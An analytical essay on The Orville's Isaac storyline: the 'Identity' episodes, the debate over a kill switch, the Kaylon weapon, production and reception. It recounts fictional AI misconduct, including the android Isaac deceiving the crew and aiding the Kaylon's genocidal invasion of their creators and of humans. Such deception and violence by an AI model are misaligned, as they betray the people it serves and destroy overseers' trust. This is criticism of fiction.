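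Isaac might find the difference hard to see. A human officer would get a hearing and perhaps a sentence with an end date, not an implanted device that let an admiral kill him at any time. Whoever held the switch would also decide what counted as betrayal, so Isaac could never safely refuse an order. Primary considered it a betrayal when Isaac saved Ty by refusing one.

The Kaylon had already tried something similar. They could switch Isaac off remotely, and did so at the start of Part 1, when they had the data they wanted. That power did not keep him loyal, and he may even have learned from the shutdown how little his people valued him once his work was done.

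The guarantee Mercer offered instead would give Halsey someone to blame after a second betrayal but do nothing to prevent it. Mercer was right that the switch resembled the Builders' methods, but the Union could have rejected it without sending Isaac straight back to work. It could have held a hearing, or kept him away from the ship's most important systems until he had earned some trust.

Claire is more careful when she tells Isaac that forgiveness takes time. Primary had told him he would always be alone, and she offers him an end to his isolation without saying when it will come. She has only begun to forgive him, and she leaves open whether he can be trusted, since a person can forgive what someone did and still not want to depend on them.

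### Charly Burke and Timmis

The subject rarely comes up in the rest of the second season. The third opens with "Electric Sheep", in which much of the crew shuns Isaac. Claire's elder son, Marcus, who has nightmares about the battle, paints the word "murderer" in Isaac's workplace. Isaac sees no need to do anything about his standing with the crew until Marcus tells him how people feel. Isaac then kills himself, but the crew revive him. He may have acted out of shame, or coldly calculated that the ship would run better without him, but either way other people's opinion of him had come to matter.

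Isaac's fiercest critic is Charly Burke, a new ensign who escaped from her ship during the battle and saw the friend she secretly loved die. Series writer David A. Goodman told Vanessa Armstrong, in *Seth MacFarlane reveals why 'The Orville' premiere revisits a major Season 2 episode*, that the show needed someone who had suffered a devastating loss and now had to serve alongside Isaac. Charly helps bring him back to life but continues to hate him.

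Persons is partly right to see Charly's hostility as the mirror image of the Kaylon's prejudice, since she does hate Kaylon in general. But her anger at Isaac is more reasonable than Primary's anger at humanity, because Isaac served the invasion that killed her friend. In Winter Is Coming's *Mark Jackson on The Orville* (2022), Jackson says Isaac is "technically responsible for a lot of deaths, but technically saved millions as well". The people Isaac saved do not cancel out the ones he helped to kill, and Charly was entitled to say so.

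In "From Unknown Graves", Timmis, the Kaylon with emotions, changes Charly Burke's mind by telling her what the Builders did to his people. She threatens to punch Isaac, then apologises to him.

Timmis also suggests that Villka, the scientist who altered him, could give Isaac emotions. Isaac declines because they wouldn't help him do his job, but Claire persuades him. In Looper's *How Mark Jackson Evokes Emotion As A Robot In The Orville*, Jackson says Isaac experiences "love, fear, loneliness and shame" for the first time. Isaac dances with Claire and tells her he loves her, but the feelings vanish after a few minutes. He belongs to a later generation of Kaylon than Timmis, and making the change permanent would erase his memory, so Claire chooses to keep him as he was.

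If Isaac first felt love after Villka's procedure, he did not save Ty in "Identity" out of love as Claire would understand it. Whatever he had before the procedure was enough to make him give up his people and his life.

Varner, in Mind Matters' *Orville: Isaac Gets To Be a Real Boy*, thinks Claire was selfish to press him. Isaac had betrayed his crew and then his own race, and suddenly having feelings about it might have driven him mad. The objection is serious, because Claire talks Isaac into an alteration for her happiness after Mercer had refused to let the Union alter him for its safety. Varner weakens the point by adding that Isaac agrees because he is a robot and does as he's told. Isaac had already shown otherwise when he refused to kill Ty, and again in his first answer to Claire.

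Penny Johnson Jerald, who plays Claire, told TV Fanatic that Claire had fallen in love with Isaac's honesty, because he "is not able to lie". That description is generous, since Isaac had let the Union believe he was on a diplomatic mission. He may never have told Claire anything false, but she had good reason to want more honesty than that.

### The weapon and the peace

By "Domino", the season's ninth episode, Isaac and Charly are working together, and with Timmis's help they build a weapon that can destroy the Kaylon. The Union tests it and threatens to use it again unless the Kaylon accept a ceasefire, which they do. The Union had earlier refused to put a kill switch in one Kaylon, but this weapon is close to a kill switch for all of them. It has better grounds this time, because the Kaylon have still been trying to exterminate everyone else. But the Kaylon accept the ceasefire under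 threat of death, so it doesn't prove that either side trusts the other.

It also fails almost at once. Admiral Perry does not believe the Kaylon will keep their word. Winter Is Coming's *"Domino" is a stunning achievement for The Orville* (2022) recounts that he steals the weapon and gives it to a new alliance of the Krill and the Moclans. They then kill him to keep the theft secret. The Moclans are Bortus's people and used to supply the Union with arms, but the Union has expelled them over their treatment of women. Their engineers start extending the weapon's range by thousands of light years. With that range, it could kill every Kaylon in the galaxy, according to TV Tropes.

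The Union could have let this happen, but Mercer proposes a temporary alliance to the Kaylon's current leader, who is also called Primary. According to Geek Girl Authority, this Primary comes aboard the Orville to plan the attack and joins Kelly, Talla, Charly and Isaac on the shuttle. The weapon is set to go off if anyone tries to disarm it, so Charly overloads the core that powers it and dies in the explosion. Mercer and Isaac speak at her funeral.

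The Union had selfish reasons for the mission, since its enemies now held the weapon and it needed allies. But Charly's death is hard to fit into the old Primary's theory, because she had hated the Kaylon, with better reason than most, and still died to stop someone else from exterminating them. TV Fanatic considers her sacrifice central to the season's long-running story. The Kaylon later form a lasting alliance with the Union, although Brett, in *Review of The Orville*, calls it uneasy.

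In "Future Unknown", the last episode of the season, Isaac marries Claire. Bortus, who had opposed reviving him after the battle, competes with Gordon to be his best man. Kaylon sit among the guests on the other side of the room, and Jackson takes this to mean that they have accepted Isaac too.

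## How the episodes were made and received

The writers had planned Isaac's betrayal before the public met him. MacFarlane told Carroll that it was "in our minds from day one". According to The Orville Wiki, Braga and Bormanis wrote the story in late 2016 or early 2017, while still working on the first season. Citing an interview with Mark Jackson, the wiki adds that the writers first intended it as that season's finale but held it over to give themselves time to develop the characters. According to the same page, MacFarlane wanted it as a grand finale for the second season, so the plan evidently changed. The scripts were ready by November 2017, fifteen months before Fox showed Part 1.

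The delay improved the story, because at the end of the first season Isaac had no romance to betray and no boy was expecting him to become his stepfather.

The long-planned shock in "Identity" is odd given what MacFarlane says he dislikes. He complained to Carroll that streaming series had come to depend on surprising the audience with "a crazy twist", whereas *The Orville* was supposed to offer a new idea each week in a story that a newcomer could follow. "Identity" has a twist and a cliffhanger, and it works best for viewers who have known Isaac for a season and a half. But MacFarlane also said that "within reason" he liked to reward viewers who had stuck with the show.

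MacFarlane was more worried about the tone. He was known for the cartoon *Family Guy*, and his first version of *The Orville* was heavy on comedy. Jon Favreau, who directed the pilot, kept telling him that the jokes were disrupting good scenes and that he didn't need them as a crutch. By the time of "Identity" he had taken the advice. He told Carroll that the two-parter had "a couple of jokes in there but that's about it", though it has more than that. Bortus sulks at the farewell party because he didn't get a corner piece of cake, and Gordon, while a prisoner of the Kaylon, recommends New Jersey to them for its bagels. Still, there are far fewer jokes than usual, and MacFarlane did not know whether people would accept that from him. "It scared the hell out of me," he said of writing Part 2, as quoted by The Orville Wiki. He told Armstrong that the two episodes were "an experiment".

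### Training the Kaylon and enlarging the battle

Before "Identity", the show had used only one Kaylon. The new episodes required a crowd of them, and the director, Jon Cassar, has given the number of performers as both 30 and 40. According to The Orville Wiki, Jackson held classes on the bridge set to teach them how Isaac walks, talks and moves his hands. He had borrowed the hand movements from Roger, the alien in MacFarlane's cartoon *American Dad!* Cassar put the two best imitators nearest the camera. His hardest shot was the one in which the Kaylon, working at a wall, all turn round at once, and he filmed it repeatedly until they moved together.

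An illustrator, Lex Cassar, came up with the idea of the guns in the Kaylon's heads. The actors wore green tracking markers on their helmets so that the effects artists could add the weapons later. The production saved money by reusing a cave set from an earlier episode as the tunnel full of bones, and by casting a production assistant, Mark Mammone, as the ensign whom the Kaylon throw out of the airlock.

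The battle over Earth was planned as a two-minute scene, but Vineyard (2019), in *Emmy Contender*, reports that it grew to ten minutes during planning. Before a production meeting, the visual effects team studied battles from *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and *Battlestar Galactica*, ordered a fleet of toy spaceships from Amazon and 3D-printed a Union fighter. At the meeting they flew the toys around by hand and filmed them with iPhones. Brandon Fayette, the digital effects supervisor, then turned the plan into "previs", the usually rough animation that film-makers use to work out shots in advance, but he made the ships look real and cut the shots together like finished footage. MacFarlane liked the result so much that he asked for all of it, and Fayette rang the effects producer, Brooke Noska, to tell her about the new length.

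The finished battle is a little shorter than that. The Television Academy's *The Orville ep209*, the entry form for the Emmy awards, gives its length as over eight minutes. Fayette remembered that it took six weeks to make, while fxguide's *The Orville’s battle of identity at FuseFX* gives eight, though the two figures may count from different starting points. FuseFX did most of the work, delivering 117 shots and nearly eight minutes of screen time, and another company, Pixomondo, made the opening of the battle. Either schedule was tight, since according to the entry form an artist spent weeks on one moment in which three Kaylon fighters destroy a Krill ship. Late in the process, MacFarlane also asked for the Kaylon spheres to be six times larger and for nine more ships to fly alongside the Orville.

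Fayette mainly wanted viewers to be able to follow the action. He thought most space battles were confusing because they cut to a cockpit and then return to a different part of the fight. In his version, when one ship blows up, the camera follows another as it flies past. The colour of the laser fire shows who is shooting: blue for the Union, green for the Krill and red for the Kaylon. The ships also explode differently. FuseFX's artists explained in VFX Voice's *VFX Battle Stations! Space Wars in THE ORVILLE* (2019) that the Kaylon spheres are so big that it takes a chain of blasts to break one up, while a Krill ship explodes in green flame. Fayette asked the writers for 70 ship names and kept a record of which ships had been lost and when. He told Vineyard that he had to make sure the same ship wasn't blown up twice.

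The wiki calls the battle a recognised landmark in television history and quotes Melissa DeLong, one of the visual effects producers who made it, describing it as the largest and most complex space battle ever shown on television. Brett, who had no stake in the episode, is a more reliable source and was nearly as impressed, ranking it among "the most elaborate and well-shot battles" in televised science fiction.

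The effects team was nominated for the 2019 Emmy for Outstanding Special Visual Effects, but the award went to *Game of Thrones*. Some accounts wrongly say the team won. VFX Voice's *The Orville Gets Serious About Cinematic VFX and No Joke Action*, published after the third season, still describes the team only as nominated. In its entry form, the team first conceded that the show "could reasonably be called a comedy", then explained that the effects had to be as polished as those of any drama.

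### How many people watched

Part 1 drew 3.05 million American viewers on the night it aired, and Part 2 drew 3.15 million. These were ordinary figures for the season, whose other episodes drew between 2.59 and 3.18 million, apart from the premiere, which drew 5.68 million because it followed a football game. A week of excited talk about the cliffhanger added only about 3 per cent to the audience for Part 2, and the following week the audience fell to 2.94 million.

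Ratings rose slightly among viewers aged 18 to 49, the group that matters most to advertisers. CinemaBlend's *How The Orville Season 2 Finale Did In The Ratings* reports that both episodes drew 0.8 per cent of that age group, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 per cent for most of the season. People who recorded the show and watched within a week nearly doubled the audience, as they did for every episode. With recordings included, Part 2 had 5.77 million viewers, slightly fewer than each of three episodes from January.

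MacFarlane nevertheless told Carroll that the two-parter was "the most popular set of episodes to date". That fits what he was reading online, though it can't refer to the size of the broadcast audience. IMDb users rated the two parts 9.4 and 9.3 out of 10, putting Part 1 almost a full point above any earlier episode. People who rate single episodes of a series tend to be its fans, so the scores show how much existing viewers loved "Identity" but are weak evidence of whether it won new ones. Cassar believed that it had, and that many people "sitting on the fence have jumped over". If so, they weren't watching the Thursday night broadcasts. The season as a whole averaged 3.16 million viewers, which TV Series Finale calculates was 27 per cent down on the first. These figures don't count people who discovered the episodes later on streaming, and Cassar may have been right about them.

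### What the critics made of it

Professional critics mostly disliked the first season. The second has a score of 100 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes, although from only 14 reviews, and "Identity" got some of the show's warmest reviews. Nearly everyone admired Part 1, but opinions differed on Part 2.

Wanserski, in The A.V. Club, gave Part 1 a B+, though he called it one of the best episodes of the series. He liked the small character moments, the descent to the Kaylon city and the real cliffhanger. As the hour ran out, he had feared that somebody would press a button and make the problem go away. He wondered whether robots that look like old action figures could be frightening, and decided that either answer was legitimate. The Spool admired the risk of making a beloved character complicit in genocide, and argued that the turn felt natural because the season had prepared for it with Claire and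 the boys. Stuart, in Sci-Fi Bulletin, gave the episode 10 out of 10 for its slow build-up and sense of menace. Rojas, in Den of Geek, gave it four stars out of five.

Rojas also connected the story to real machines, asking how many people already thought of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, as a friend, and whether the imagined affection of a companion robot might one day be enough to satisfy its owner. He asked how much more attached the crew would have been if Isaac had pretended to love them back. It is a good question because companies that sell companions have a strong incentive to make them pretend.

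A week later Rojas gave Part 2 one star fewer than Part 1. He found it exciting but unoriginal, with solutions "taken from the galactic space force sci-fi handbook". The prisoners escape through the air vents, which, he joked, no alien ever thinks to secure, and an old enemy turns up in time to win the battle. He was more bothered that the action had crowded out the ideas of Part 1. He would have liked a conversation about whether advanced machines might develop emotions. "Instead, Isaac rips off Primary's head," he wrote. The Spool similarly called the episode "shallow" and regretted that it left so little time for the Kaylon's "legitimate plight", though it thought the battle stunning and MacFarlane's acting more intense than usual. It also thought the mission to the Krill felt like filler, and would have sent Mercer to plead with the Krill agent who had once seduced him, instead of sending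 Kelly and Gordon to a stranger.

Wanserski, by contrast, raised his grade to an A in The A.V. Club. He praised the "hard brutality" of the ensign's death and said he could always tell what was happening in the battle, so Fayette's work on the camera had succeeded. He found the appeal to the Krill "fun and unexpected", whereas Rojas saw it as a stock device. But he thought it silly that the shuttle, in the middle of nowhere with fifteen minutes of air left, met three Krill ships almost at once. Snowden, reviewing Part 2 for Space.com, called the series the best science fiction on television. His only complaint was that Isaac had never used the guns in his head before, even when they would have been useful.

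Rojas and The Spool have the stronger case about Part 2. A network hour holds about 45 minutes of story without advertisements, so expanding the battle from two minutes to eight left less time for other scenes. Mercer's deleted scene about evolution was much the kind of conversation Rojas found missing. Whether it was cut to make room for the battle or because it was weak, the episode gives the Kaylon's history only a few lines in a briefing room. But many people loved the action. According to The Orville Wiki, Den of Geek named Part 2 the fifth-best television episode of 2019, despite its own three-star review.

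### What the show did next

Stuart gave Part 2 a score of 10 out of 10 in Sci-Fi Bulletin and praised the episode for refusing to restore the status quo. He warned that if the show now backed away from the consequences, it would be "an act of cowardice it would never recover from". The show focused on other things for most of the next two months.

The rest of the season didn't deal with what Isaac had done, more because of scheduling than cowardice. MacFarlane told Armstrong that those episodes had already been written when the reaction came in, and that only then did the writers realise what they had left out. He reads a great deal of what viewers post on Reddit, YouTube, Twitter and Instagram, which he says is sometimes torture, and this time he found that people wanted to know about the aftermath. He promised Carroll in 2019 that the third season would take it up, and its first episode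 did in 2022. MacFarlane explained the gap by saying that there had been conflict on the ship all along "that maybe we weren't seeing". This was an after-the-fact fix, and viewers had waited more than three years for it, but it let the writers treat the crew's anger as something that had been building up rather than something the show had forgotten.

He doesn't seem to have meant the Kaylon as a forecast. Within six months of the episodes, which showed that the Kaylon had killed billions of their creators, he complained to Carroll that Hollywood had become too preoccupied with science gone wrong. He accepted that stories need some of that, but objected to getting nothing else. He hoped that in a world "where the Terminator doesn't come true", people and artificial intelligence would learn from each other.

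The Orville Wiki, a fan site, dates the series' renewal for a fourth season to 8 August 2024. This is weaker evidence than an announcement from Hulu would be, and a renewal does not guarantee that the season will be filmed.
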